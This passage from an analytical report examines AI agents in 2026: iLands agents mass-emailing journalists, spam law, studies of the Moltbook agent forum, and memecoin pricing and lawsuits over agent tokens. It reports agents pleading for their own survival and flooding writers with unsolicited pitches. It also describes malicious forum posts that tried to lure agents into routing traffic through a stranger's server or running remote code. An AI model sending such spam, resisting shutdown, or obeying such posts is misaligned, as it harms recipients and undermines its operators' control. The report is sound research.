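On iLands, no single party has all of an operator's powers. The owner creates the agent and pays for it, but the company can evidently restart it after the money runs out. An owner who let an agent run out of money because it was pestering journalists would have had good reason to think it had stopped for good. The restarts also make the agents' pleas for survival look worse, because the company could revive a stopped agent whenever it wanted, without a stranger's $20. What the revived agents told Koebler isn't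 independent testimony, because the company had restarted them to answer his questions.

### Why polite emails add up to spam

Almost everyone who writes for the public occasionally gets an email from a stranger who wants work, and ordinary norms allow such emails. An agent that learned this norm from human writing could reasonably conclude that one courteous pitch is fine. Pike's case shows that even one email can offend, but most people would delete Christopher's and forget about it.

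Suppose 27,000 agents each send one email a week, and each email takes a minute to read. If the agents spread them evenly over 2,000 people who write about technology, each person gets 13 or 14 a week. But agents built on similar models and using similar searches will tend to find the same people. If half the emails go to the 200 people who are easiest to find, each of them gets about 67 a week and spends over an hour reading them, even though each agent takes up only a minute of one person's time.

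These numbers are invented, but Sebo's case fits the pattern. The 40 emails he received in a week could have come from 40 agents writing once each, about one in 675 of those on the platform, even if none of the others contacted him.

No agent could see the total, because each knows only about the emails it sent. Limiting how many emails each agent may send does little good when even one per agent is too many. A limit per recipient would work, but only the company can enforce it, and it would be severe. If each of the 2,000 people got at most one iLands email a month, each agent would have a turn about once every 13 months. Other platforms could still send their own emails.

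That doesn't entirely excuse the agents. A thoughtful person would hesitate to write if they knew that thousands of others had the same idea, and some agents clearly did know, because they were pitching stories about shopfronts full of sellers and no buyers. People aren't always good at this either. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp rise in promotional emails that look as if a person had asked an AI to find 500 writers and send each one a customised message. In that case one person decides to send the mass mailing, but on iLands it can happen without anyone deciding on it.

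Some agents held back when they found a written rule against AI work. Yun skipped an outlet that published a policy against AI-written submissions. Codega (2026), in *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module*, followed the public log of an agent called Valdris, which emailed the games site Rascal News on 11 September to advertise an adventure. The next day, Valdris read that another site, EN World, didn't accept AI-generated work, so it didn't email them. After someone at Rascal replied with the site's policy against AI, Valdris recorded that Rascal "said no today". Codega thinks Valdris's owner probably told it to market the adventure, so the decision not to email EN World may have been more the agent's own than the decision to pitch.

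### Spam law and spam filters

Smith complained that iLands' approach "does not respect CAN-SPAM laws". The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is the main American law on commercial email. It permits unsolicited advertising but requires truthful sender details and subject lines, a postal address and a working way to opt out. Senders must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. An offer to check facts for $25 is probably commercial email under the Act. The pitches sent before mid-September apparently had no unsubscribe link, so Smith seems to have been right about those. The thank-you to Pike sold nothing, so the Act would not cover it.

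The EU's ePrivacy Directive is stricter. It generally requires consent before anyone sends marketing email to an individual, so an unsubscribe link alone wouldn't make a cold pitch lawful.

It is less clear who would be liable, since nobody can sue an agent. CAN-SPAM exempts companies that only carry a message automatically when "another person" has chosen the recipients. Tang's defence, that no human had chosen them, may be a good answer to Berg, but it could cause problems in court because it suggests that the exemption doesn't apply. None of the reports mentions a regulator taking an interest.

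Since 2024 Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to offer one-click unsubscribing and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google counts all messages from a domain together. The iLands agents shared a domain, so Google could see their combined volume, which no individual agent could see, and could penalise all of them for it.

Spam filters were probably the most effective sanction the agents faced, and agents complained about them in several emails to Koebler. But a sender can't tell whether an email went to spam or was read and ignored, so an agent can learn little from being filtered. A reply like Rascal's is much more informative, but writing it takes up more of the recipient's time, which the emails were already wasting.

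The agents kept emailing, but their pitches changed from offering research to offering stories about how nobody wanted their research. They seem to have been adapting to what might sell rather than to what recipients wanted, although one would also expect this change from agents whose main experience by then was failing to sell anything. Experiments on whether agents can learn from sanctions need better-controlled feedback than these agents received.

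### What recipients can't count

| Recipient | Period | Emails reported |
|---|---|---|
| Futurism | Six weeks to 15 September 2026 | More than a dozen |
| Ernie Smith | Three days to 11 September | More than a dozen |
| Jeff Sebo | About a week in September | About 40 |
| Jason Koebler | By 8 December | Hundreds, still arriving several times a day |

These counts can't be scaled up to a total. All four recipients are easy to find and write about technology or AI, so they have probably received far more such emails than the average person. Even the emails in a single inbox can be hard to count. An iLands agent called Favour compared the figures in Smith's article and found "half a dozen" in two days, over a dozen in three days, and a screenshot of several from three hours (favour_ilands (2026), in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*). These figures could all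 be true, but they imply quite different rates.

An inbox also gives no information about agents that never email its owner. Favour said that, unlike the agents in Smith's inbox, it had consent because it published where people came looking. Another featured agent, a songwriter called Rob, advertises through a public shopfront instead of sending cold emails. There might be a few hundred agents on iLands that behave like this, or tens of thousands. Koebler doesn't think the episode is much evidence of how useful AI agents are in general.

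Willison could open AI Village's logs and see what an agent had done minute by minute. iLands presumably has similar records. Its headline statistics for October include the number of pieces of agent-created content (3,297,065), but not how many emails were sent or how many agents sent them.

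## Observation at scale: what agents posted on Moltbook

Anyone can download posts from Moltbook, the Reddit-like forum for AI agents, whereas nobody outside iLands can count the emails its agents sent. By the end of March 2026, researchers had collected more than two million Moltbook posts. The posts don't show who decided on their content, and researchers disagree sharply about how much of Moltbook humans wrote.

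### Millions of accounts, far fewer posters

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. An operator registers an agent and receives a key, a kind of password that the agent's software sends with each post. Agents can post in topical communities called submolts, comment, and vote. The votes an agent receives add up to a score called karma.

Anyone with the key can post on Moltbook, although the site presents itself as a place where agents talk and humans watch. Moltbook has no way to determine whether a post came from a language model, a short script or a person. The site added a verification puzzle in early February, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that people can get past it by hand or with a language model's help.

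Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million agents, but that number is unreliable. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found the site's database open to the public, and its records showed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 accounts each. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that nothing limited how fast one person could register accounts.

Moltbook reported over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Ayan, whose data run to 29 March and cover about 93% of posts and 79% of comments, found only 175,036 accounts that had written anything, under 7% of the February figure.

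### Posts that mint tokens

Those accounts mostly posted crypto token operations rather than conversation. Ayan puts 62.8% of 2.19 million posts in this category. Most of these use MBC-20, a protocol introduced by outside developers rather than Moltbook. A typical post is a single line of code containing the protocol's name, the operation "mint", the ticker CLAW and the amount 100. A separate website reads the post and credits the account with 100 CLAW. If the operator has linked a wallet, the account can later claim the tokens on a blockchain called Base.

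The accounts that minted tokens were largely different from those that held discussions. Ayan counts 115,648 accounts that made token posts and 62,402 that held discussions, with 3.6% doing both. (The counts differ slightly between parts of the paper.) Many of the minters may not have been agents in any useful sense, since posting the same line of code repeatedly doesn't require a language model. On 9 February alone, 73,750 accounts made their first post, and 96% of that day's 371,221 posts were token operations.

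Of the accounts that both minted tokens and joined discussions, 58% minted first, and they tended to move towards discussion over time. Ayan suggests that operators started with an easy task and later gave their agents something else to do, or that the rewards for minting fell. These explanations seem more likely than agents losing interest in money.

Other studies give quite different figures for how much of Moltbook was about money. Li, Ma and colleagues sorted 106,136 English posts by their titles and put 18% under an economic theme that covers minting, trading signals and agents hiring each other. Their data end on 4 February, five days before the flood of mint posts. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used data running to the end of February and found MBC-20 code in 57.2% of posts.

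| Source | Period in 2026 | Posts collected |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Ma and colleagues | To 4 February | 122,438 |
| *The Moltbook Illusion* | 27 January to 10 February | 226,938 |
| 10a Labs | 28 January to 13 February | 228,684 |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 1,044,201 |
| Ayan | 27 January to 29 March | 2,194,643 |

The second and third collections both span 9 February, but each has fewer posts in total than Ayan counts for that day alone. They must have missed most of that day's posts, although *The Moltbook Illusion* describes its collection as the complete public record. So a percentage "of Moltbook posts" can refer to very different sets of posts in different papers.

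Ayan finds that 10.6% of discussion posts are about crypto and finance, which is probably the most useful figure on what agents talk about. Some of these posts would have suited iLands. One agent in Li, Ma and colleagues' sample wrote that it wanted to be the first "to pay my own server bills".

Memecoin promoters arrived within days. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34.1% of messages in the first three and a half days were exact copies of other messages. One message, which read "the president has arrived!" and directed readers to a submolt for a Trump-themed memecoin, appeared 2,050 times, and a variant appeared another 715 times. This repetition is poor evidence that any agent had considered whether the coin was worth recommending. Elsewhere, traders excited by the idea of sentient machines pushed a memecoin's price up by 1,800%, according to *The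 Moltbook Illusion*.

### Replies without conversation

Agents on Moltbook replied quickly but rarely continued the conversation. In Holtz's data, half of the posts that received a comment got the first one within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. When one agent had replied to another, the other had ever replied back in only about 20% of cases. Holtz cites rates of 30% to 70% for human social networks.

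Ayan argues that such findings arise partly from counting mint posts together with discussion. This can't explain Holtz's result, because Holtz's data predate the flood of mint posts. Ayan's figure for discussion alone, 2.69%, is also lower than Holtz's. The two studies may count replies slightly differently, but neither found much back-and-forth.

Ayan makes a better defence of the agents by noting that their comments were at least on topic. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, comments scored 0.182 against the posts they answered and 0.117 against random posts. The difference is small but, with 50,000 pairs in each group, it isn't due to chance.

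The agents' software explains much of this. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, examined everything that one typical OpenClaw agent reads before it writes on Moltbook. Instructions, tool descriptions, persona files and notes took up about 25,300 model tokens. A post of ordinary length adds 200, less than 0.8% of the total. Unless the agent makes a note of an exchange, it forgets the exchange by the next heartbeat, and forgetting that quickly would make even a clever person bad at conversation.

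The same files help explain why so many agents wrote about consciousness and memory. OpenClaw's persona template contains the line "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". A model that reads this before every post, along with encouragement to have opinions, can write about forgetting without a human prompt or an inner life. One agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember", which is a dramatic but fair description of how OpenClaw works.

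Estimates of how often agents posted about consciousness and identity depend heavily on the method. Li, Ma and colleagues put 31% of posts under consciousness and identity, while Ayan puts 7.4% of discussion posts under consciousness, identity and memory. Holtz reports that 68% of unique messages contained an identity-related word, but the list includes "think", "feel" and "self", so a reply beginning "I think" would count.

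Few agents were rude. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit and found that the agents' discussions were less toxic and their comments longer, at 68 words against 34. Ayan searched 815,735 discussion posts for racial and homophobic slurs and found 105 matches, mostly in spam. If language models tended to become abusive whenever someone gave them an account, Moltbook should have had more abuse. Lobstar Wilde's mockery and MJ Rathbun's attack look unusual by comparison, which fits the view that their personas and operators contributed a lot to their behavior. The comparison is imperfect because Moltbook agents mostly addressed each other and received few requests from strangers that they could refuse or mock.

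### KingMolt and the pursuit of karma

Some accounts openly sought status. One, KingMolt, proclaimed itself the site's king. When 10a Labs grouped the most heavily discussed posts by subject, twelve were about kingdoms, leadership and power struggles. These posts averaged 1,221 comments but only 38 upvotes.

Even a thousand comments on a royal thread are weak evidence that other agents took the royal claims seriously. Ayan found that 3,504 very long threads contained over half of all the comments on Moltbook, and that a handful of bots had filled them with short, formulaic replies. The royal threads had 32 comments for every upvote, so most of their audience may have been accounts that replied to everything.

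There is more direct evidence that no agent stayed influential for long. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ranked agents each day by how much attention they received, giving more weight to attention from prominent agents. The accounts at the top kept changing. The researchers also posted questions asking which users were influential and which posts were representative. The agents never settled on the same names, and they made up some of their answers.

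It is harder to say whether KingMolt wanted to be king, since its operator may have typed "you are a king" into its persona file. Moltbook encouraged agents to seek attention by making karma scores public and advising them to engage with others. It also rewarded conformity. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, posts on subjects suggested in the site's instructions averaged 38 upvotes, while the rest averaged fewer than 8. Karma was the second most common subject among heavily discussed posts, and many of the posts about it criticised the leaderboard.

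### Scams and manipulation

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and found that 18.28% were toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these fell into the "manipulative" category, which made up 12.88% of all posts, while the toxic and malicious categories together made up about 5%. The "manipulative" category includes flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric, and 10a Labs warns that it may include too many posts.

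The finding that 1.48% of posts were malicious is more solid because a security specialist reviewed those posts. One offered free access to Claude, but an agent that accepted would have sent all its traffic through a stranger's server. Another invited agents to join a "Hospital" by running one short command, which would have executed whatever code a server returned. A third was headed "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now".

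A few accounts produced a lot of the bad material. On 31 January two accounts that probably had the same operator, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. 10a Labs' description of these posts suggests that most or all of them count as harmful. If so, one person may be responsible for about a sixth of the harmful total. Because the 18% is a share of posts, the share of agents that misbehaved could be far lower.

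The study measures what agents could encounter on the site, not how they responded. An agent with good judgement would have ignored the offer of free Claude access, but 10a Labs didn't try to find out how many accepted it.

### How much did humans write?

In the first week, posts in which agents founded a religion, claimed to be conscious or called for the end of humanity spread far beyond Moltbook. The sceptics' case is strongest where it concerns particular posts and accounts:

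- Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots. Some led to human marketing accounts, and others showed posts that had never been on the site.
- The news site 404 Media found that the exposed database let anyone post as any agent.
- Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the sample of *The Moltbook Illusion*, nearly all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a script working through a list.
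- The slogan that Hackerclaw posted thousands of times included the words "No more humans".

*The Moltbook Illusion* goes much further and concludes that humans were overwhelmingly behind the viral stories. It relies on the timing method described earlier, in which irregular posting suggests a human. The study identified the first account to post about each of six viral themes, and none of those accounts posted on a clearly regular schedule.

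This result is weaker than it sounds, because the study could classify only four of the six accounts, and only 15.3% of all classified accounts were regular. Even if the timing of an account's posts had nothing to do with starting viral stories, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of the four was regular.

The study's second argument is that the themes faded after an outage in early February, when every operator had to log their agent in again. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, which the study takes as a sign that they had depended on human effort. But the phrase "my human", which the study attributes to Moltbook's own instructions, fell by a factor of almost four, while talk of consciousness fell by a factor of only two and a half. A drop therefore doesn't show whether humans or the instructions prompted a theme. The themes may also have faded because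 the joke got old. Anti-human posts were always fewer than one in 200, which is less than the headlines suggested.

The study also used the outage to validate its timing method, but this validation has serious problems. Every agent needed a human to log it in again, so the order in which accounts came back mostly shows which owners were paying attention. The study also contradicts itself about that order. It reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours were irregular, and concludes that human-prompted accounts returned first. Elsewhere it explains a surge of regular accounts after the restart by saying that they resumed before human operators did.

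Another figure suggests the method may be counting accounts that aren't agents. The study assumes that agents check Moltbook at most once every four hours, or six times a day, yet the accounts it classifies as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day. Some may have been agents on a faster schedule, since Dube and colleagues give a range of 30 minutes to four hours. Others could have been simple scripts on a timer, which would score as perfectly autonomous without making any decisions.

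There is good evidence that people staged some of the most famous posts, but the estimate that 54.8% of classifiable accounts were under human influence deserves little confidence. Both sides also tend to draw too sharp a line between human and agent authorship. 10a Labs describes the agents as having "delegated agency": a person writes the instructions, and the agent then posts for days without anyone approving each message. Operators may keep steering their agents after that. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study, credits humans with keeping their agents' output novel as it became repetitive. The work of Dube and colleagues suggests that the files OpenClaw and Moltbook supply to everyone are a third source of what agents post, besides the human and the model.

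Some findings hold regardless of who wrote the posts. The token operations took place, and a dangerous command typed by a human is just as dangerous to an agent that reads it. The site also lacked conversation, though it is less certain that this describes the agents. But the posts don't support any conclusion about what the agents believed or wanted. A manifesto against humanity might come from a person having fun, a persona file or a model continuing a theme it had just read, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

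### Complaints that the minters never read

The flood of mint posts accidentally tested whether agents would defend a norm. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the minting in submolts unrelated to crypto. About a third of these, 305, were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 invaded submolts where agents discussed the protocol, and in 30 of 60 others that the mint posts had never reached.

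These complaints are some of the best evidence that agents on Moltbook objected to conduct they regarded as out of place, but there was only about one for every 2,000 mint posts. They were also unlikely to have much effect where they were posted. So few accounts both minted and talked that most minters probably never visited those discussions, and a script that only posts lines of code wouldn't have read the criticism anyway. Minting slowed after mid-February, but nothing in the data connects this with the complaints.

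The same paper makes a broader claim about norms that is less convincing. The researchers grouped similar posts within each submolt and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear norm. It classified 406 of the 861 groups as doing so, but many of these were groups of mint posts. Those posts are uniform, but a norm also requires disapproval of deviation, so the 305 complaints are better evidence of norms than the 406 groups.

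Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for warnings. They marked a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "use" or "should", which 18.4% of posts did, and marked a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". Instructions drew a larger share of such comments than other posts did. Agents may have been warning each other about dangerous advice, which would have been useful given the malicious posts on the site, but the method can't distinguish a rebuke from agreement. If one agent writes that others should check code before they run it, and a second replies that unchecked code is unsafe, the study counts the post as an instruction and the reply as enforcing a norm, even though the two agents agree.

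Shunning is even harder to detect. Feng and colleagues report that agents tended to disengage from hostile posts rather than escalate, which might be a mild form of shunning. But 65.6% of the posts in their data received no comments, so an agent would have little reason to take silence as a rebuke.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether feedback changed what agents did. Li, Li and Zhou took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and found that its next ten posts were no more like the popular ones. The result looked the same when they shuffled the scores at random. Agents' later posts also didn't become more similar to the posts they had commented on.

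Feng and colleagues, on the other hand, conclude that agents respond strongly to upvotes, because popular agents wrote most of their posts after their highest-scoring one. The two results could both be right, since the first concerns what agents wrote and the second how much they wrote. But the second has a simpler explanation. Moltbook's audience was busiest at the start. Ayan found that half of all comments had appeared by day 9, but half of all posts only by day 16. An agent's most popular post would therefore tend to come early, before most of its others, even if the agent never looked at its score.

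Feng and colleagues also found that agents drifted away from the interests stated in their profiles after a popular post, though agents were drifting anyway. Average similarity between profile and posts fell from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh. Even the first-day average was only slightly above the median of 0.49 for random pairings of agents and posts.

The most direct test of correction is *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), which compared how people on Reddit and agents on Moltbook react when someone disputes what they have written. The agents almost never returned to the discussion, but when they did, they often made a proper correction. This gap between ability and behaviour doesn't look like a failure of judgement in the usual sense, because agents can't judge objections they never read.

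According to Dube and colleagues, Moltbook's instructions rank responding above upvoting, commenting and posting, but telling agents to respond doesn't seem to have been enough. In a controlled follow-up to the comparison with Reddit, the researchers found that an agent had to see the criticism itself, not just a notification.

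## Market and court records: what the tokens were worth and who gained

Trading and court records show that holders of famous agents' tokens could usually have sold them only for far less than the quoted values. Much of the money taken out went to early traders, launch sites and, according to two lawsuits, the people who ran the projects. Press coverage has nonetheless often used a token's price to show how well an agent is doing.

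### How pump.fun sets a price

GOAT began on pump.fun, where a buyer doesn't need to find a seller. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, explain how this works. (Giulio Marino is not the Bill Marino of Marino and Juels.) A creator pays a few dollars, the site's software mints a billion units, and people buy them from a pool that contains SOL and the new token. The pool follows the constant-product rule:

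x × y = k

Here x is the amount of SOL in the pool, y is the number of tokens, and k stays constant as people trade. A buyer puts in SOL and receives the number of tokens that keeps x × y equal to k. The price of the next token is x ÷ y, so every purchase raises the price and every sale lowers it.

A new token's pool holds no SOL, which would imply a price of zero, so Pump.fun starts the count at 30 imaginary SOL and 1,073 million tokens, of which 793.1 million are real. Ignoring fees, the first person to spend 1 SOL gets about 34.6 million tokens. The real tokens sell out once buyers have spent a total of 85 SOL, and the last SOL buys only about 2.5 million. By then the price has risen by a factor of (115 ÷ 30)², or nearly 15, as it does for any token that sells out, whichever agent it is named after.

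The token then "graduates", meaning that the site moves the 85 SOL into an ordinary pool, along with 206.9 million tokens it had held back, and drops the imaginary amounts. The Block's *Pump.fun sees rapid decline in graduating tokens as memecoin frenzy fizzles out* values the money in a new pool at around $17,000. The token's market capitalisation at graduation is about 411 SOL, or $82,000 if a SOL costs $200, nearly five times the money in the pool. In Marino and colleagues' data, half of the tokens that graduated did so within 4.4 minutes, so their early buyers had little time to study them.

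### What a large holding would fetch

Suppose a pool holds D dollars and T tokens, and someone sells n tokens to it. The pool now has T + n tokens, so the rule requires D × T ÷ (T + n) dollars to remain. The seller gets the rest:

proceeds = D × n ÷ (T + n)

A hypothetical pool holds 10 million tokens and $84,000, so the quoted price is $0.0084 per token. At that price, 52.4 million tokens are worth about $440,000, but selling them all would bring in only $84,000 × 52.4 ÷ 62.4, or about $70,500, and would push the price down by 97%. The first 9.1 million tokens would bring in $40,000, and the remaining 43.3 million only another $30,500. No holding could bring in more than the $84,000 in the pool.

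Lobstar Wilde mistakenly gave away tokens quoted at about $442,000, and the recipient raised about $40,000 from them, or 9% of that value. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that he sold only part of the gift, so the $40,000 isn't the value of the whole gift. The price rose afterwards, so he may have been able to sell the rest on better terms. But the headline figure of $450,000 is clearly a poor guide to how much cash he could have raised that afternoon.

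The same formula shows that buyers can't all make a profit, even on a token that has just graduated. Together they hold 793.1 million tokens, worth about 326 SOL at the quoted price. If they all sold to the new pool, they would get about 67 SOL, less than the 85 SOL they paid.

The gap also widens as a token's price rises. Under the constant-product rule, the SOL in a pool grows with the square root of the price. If the price rises a hundredfold, the market capitalisation does too, but the pool holds only ten times as much SOL unless someone deposits more.

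### Were the agents millionaires?

The title of Horowitz and Andreessen's podcast announcement, *Truth Terminal*, describes the agent as a bot that "became a crypto millionaire". That was in October 2024. According to Blockworks, people had by then given its wallet nearly two million GOAT, and the token's market capitalisation was above $800 million. At $0.80 each, the wallet's GOAT was worth about $1.6 million on paper.

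If GOAT's pool had started with the amounts above and grown only through trading, it would have held about 2.1 million GOAT and $1.7 million of SOL. Selling the wallet's two million GOAT would then have brought in roughly $800,000. More money may well have been available in other pools, since popular tokens attract them. But news that Truth Terminal was selling its own religion's coin would presumably have scared off buyers.

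The quoted values of some of the wallet's other holdings should be discounted more heavily. Someone turned the SCOOP outline from the old Claude transcripts into a real memecoin and sent Truth Terminal the allocation it asked for, half the supply. Blockworks valued this at over $7 million in the morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Even if SCOOP's pool had held the other half of the supply, selling Truth Terminal's half would have fetched at most half its quoted value.

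By 2025, when press estimates of the wallet peaked at $50 million or more, it was probably worth at least $1 million, since selling its holdings at 3% of those prices would have raised that much. But "millionaire" was never a good description of the agent, because it couldn't move the money itself.

Lobstar Wilde could spend its money but had only about $300,000 by its operator's count. Grok apparently had no information about its wallet. None of these agents clearly had a million dollars that it could both raise and spend.

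### How few tokens get anywhere

Crawford (2026), in *Pump.fun Memecoins See 68% Die on Launch Day, Study Finds*, reports a study by the data company CoinGecko of 18.67 million pump.fun tokens. About 12.8 million of them, or 68.67%, last traded on the day they launched.

A more famous statistic is unreliable. In July 2026 Arati Uday Kamat, an independent researcher, reported that only 0.198% of 832,941 pump.fun launches had graduated within 24 hours. Exchange blogs and news sites repeated the figure in many languages. Kamat withdrew it in September, and explains in *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin “Success”* (2026) that the analysis had counted any token not observed graduating as "not graduated".

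The software that collected the data checked a list of the 50 newest tokens once a minute. It recorded a graduation only if a token was marked as complete while still on that list. After 24 hours it labelled every other token a "timeout", including any that had graduated after dropping off the list. The corrected paper, *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (Kamat, 2026), covers 749,816 launches over 29 days, or about 18 a minute. At that rate a token would drop off the list in roughly three minutes. The typical successful token in Marino and colleagues' data took 4.4 minutes to graduate, so the software could easily have missed more than half of the graduations.

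Marino and colleagues avoided this problem by reading transactions directly from the blockchain. Of 655,770 tokens launched in September 2025, 4,338 graduated, or 0.66% (the paper gives 0.63%). In the last three months of 2024, when GOAT appeared, the rate peaked at under 2%, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025). So the usual rate is probably several times Kamat's original figure but still tiny, and GOAT's billion-dollar valuation is very weak evidence of what a typical token would be worth.

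Kamat also tested whether a token's features at launch could predict the label it would get. The model did well on the first 15 days of data, which Kamat had used to build it, but no better than chance on the next 14. In the first period, tokens that listed a Telegram group had about 7.5 times the odds of a "graduated" label. Either the market or the faulty collection method changed within a month, and either change is a reason to be wary of anyone selling rules for picking winners. Kamat (2026) has also withdrawn all the numbers in a companion paper on coordinated early buyers, because the purchase records included sales and missed many purchases.

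### Who took the money out

A memecoin has no earnings, so any money one trader takes out must have come from another. Because of fees, traders as a group lose money.

Early buyers do best, provided they sell. Marino and colleagues calculate the return from buying as the count rises and holding until graduation. Someone who bought when the count stood at 50 SOL (20 of them real) would multiply the investment by 5.3 if the token graduated, but only 10% of such tokens did. If the rest became worthless, the average loss would be 47%. At 100 SOL, the chance of graduation was about 64%, but the possible gain was so small that the average loss was still about 16%. Real traders can sell sooner, so these figures overstate the losses of attentive traders.

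The most profitable address that Marino and colleagues found took out 9,373 SOL in a month, or nearly $1.9 million at $200 per SOL. It made 1,793 sales and no purchases. The researchers suspect such addresses collect tokens that other addresses bought, so the true profit is unknown and the figure is poor evidence of trading talent.

Launch sites and fee recipients earn money whether a token's price rises or falls. In September 2025, pump.fun charged 1.25% on each trade during a token's launch phase, with 0.3% going to the token's creator and 0.95% to the site. Miller (2025), in *Record Earnings of $15.5 Million for Pump.fun Creators Following Project Ascend Launch*, reports that creators earned $15.5 million in one week that month, $1.5 million more than the site. Together, creators and the site earned $29.5 million that week. Marino and colleagues estimate that the SOL remaining at the end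 of September in all the tokens launched that month was worth about $32 million, which is the most that holders of those tokens could have withdrawn. The week's fees were nearly as large, although they include fees from trading in older tokens.

The site has stayed profitable since. In October 2026 it moved 129,797 SOL of fee income, worth about $14.06 million, to the exchange Kraken, according to EconoTimes' *Pumpfun Transfers 129,797 Solana (SOL) to Kraken, Worth About $14.06 Million*.

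Promoters now get a share as well. *Pump Fun paid $700K to callers shilling mostly tiny tokens* (Lyon, 2026) describes a scheme that pays people according to how much trading their public tips attract. One user made almost $50,000. Of the top 50 earners, 80% recommended tokens with an average market capitalisation below $100,000. For the same amount of trading, a promoter earns the same whether followers make or lose money.

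Operators are the hardest group to assess, because one person can use many addresses. Pump.fun advertises "no presales, no team allocations", which means that creators get no free tokens, but they can still be the first buyers. The complaint in *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), a proposed class action over the agent Zerebro, alleges that Zerebro's founders did this in October 2024. They allegedly bought 153,285,714 ZEREBRO, about 15% of the supply, in the same transaction that created the token, and held about 17% before the public could take part.

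The complaint describes these tokens as costing effectively nothing. By the constant-product rule, the first purchase cost exactly 5 SOL before fees, or about $1,000 at $200 per SOL. Such an exact figure suggests that the complaint has the transaction right. Its description of the cost is also roughly fair, since $1,000 is very little for a sixth of the supply of a token that later made the news.

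The complaint also alleges that the founders spread their tokens over many addresses to fake a busy market. Ten of these addresses allegedly received 22,991 tokens each in a single transaction and made about $200,000 each from trading. The plaintiff's lawyers say they traced more than $12 million to exchanges and estimate the total taken at about $50 million. They allege that the agent had no independent control over its wallets or social media accounts, and needed people to configure and supervise it.

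These are one side's claims, and the $50 million is an estimate by people suing for damages. Anyone can check the transfers on the blockchain, but identifying who owned each address takes more inference. If the claims are true, Zerebro's fortune mainly reflects what its founders did and provides almost no evidence about the agent.

### The ai16z lawsuit

The largest dispute over an agent token concerned ai16z. Shaw Walters, a co-author of the Eliza paper, launched it in October 2024 as an investment fund that an AI agent would manage. Its name imitated a16z, short for Andreessen Horowitz, and the agent was called Marc AIndreessen. The real Marc Andreessen posted about it within days. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) reports that the token's market capitalisation then reached nearly $100 million and soon fell to about $50 million.

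At that stage the agent wasn't investing the fund's money. In notes from launch week, ai16z (2024) said the agent would trade autonomously "in the near future". The project later renamed itself ElizaOS, and documentation under that name describes a first stage with simulated trades and "no actual token custody". The agent would score people's investment tips by how much it would have made from them, and the number of tokens a person held would also affect the weight it gave their tips.

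ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* reports that the token peaked at about $2.47 on 2 January 2025, with a market capitalisation above $2.6 billion. According to the site's account of the later complaint, the most profitable trader had realised $39 million by 11 January, and the price had fallen 92% by March.

Burwick Law, a firm representing buyers, filed a proposed class action in New York in April 2026. Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* gives the case number as 1:26-cv-3238. The complaint identified at least 3,945 addresses that had lost money. In ClaimDepot's summary, the buyers alleged that:

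- People operated the agent, although the project had advertised it as autonomous.
- The project used Andreessen Horowitz's reputation without permission.
- Walters said in November 2024 that there would be no new coin, while already working on one called ELIZA. An older coin with the same name fell about 87% when the new one came out, and an address linked to a managing partner had sold its holdings just before the announcement.
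- When the project replaced its token in late 2025, it increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion and gave existing holders only 60% of it. The rest went to private investors, the team and entities that the defendants controlled.

If the last allegation is true, holders lost 40% of their stake. They would have received 60% of 11 billion tokens, or six new tokens for each old one, but they needed ten to keep the same share because the supply had grown tenfold.

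The claim about autonomy is harder to judge. A buyer who read the launch notes would have known that autonomous trading was still a plan. On 30 October 2024, two months before the price peaked, the news site Protos also reported that humans were operating the agent. Both sources weaken the argument that nobody could have known. But most people who buy a memecoin don't read its documentation, and a project can mislead them with its advertising even if it tells the truth elsewhere. A court would have had to look at what the defendants were saying in January 2025, when buyers were paying the highest prices.

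The parties settled, so no court decided the question. Walters announced on X in early August that the team had handed over its remaining treasury and available funds, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project couldn't afford to fight it.

A settlement on these terms is weak evidence for either side. A defendant with little money left may reasonably give it up to avoid years of legal fees, whether or not the accusations are true. Plaintiffs with a strong case may accept that money because the defendant couldn't pay a larger judgment.

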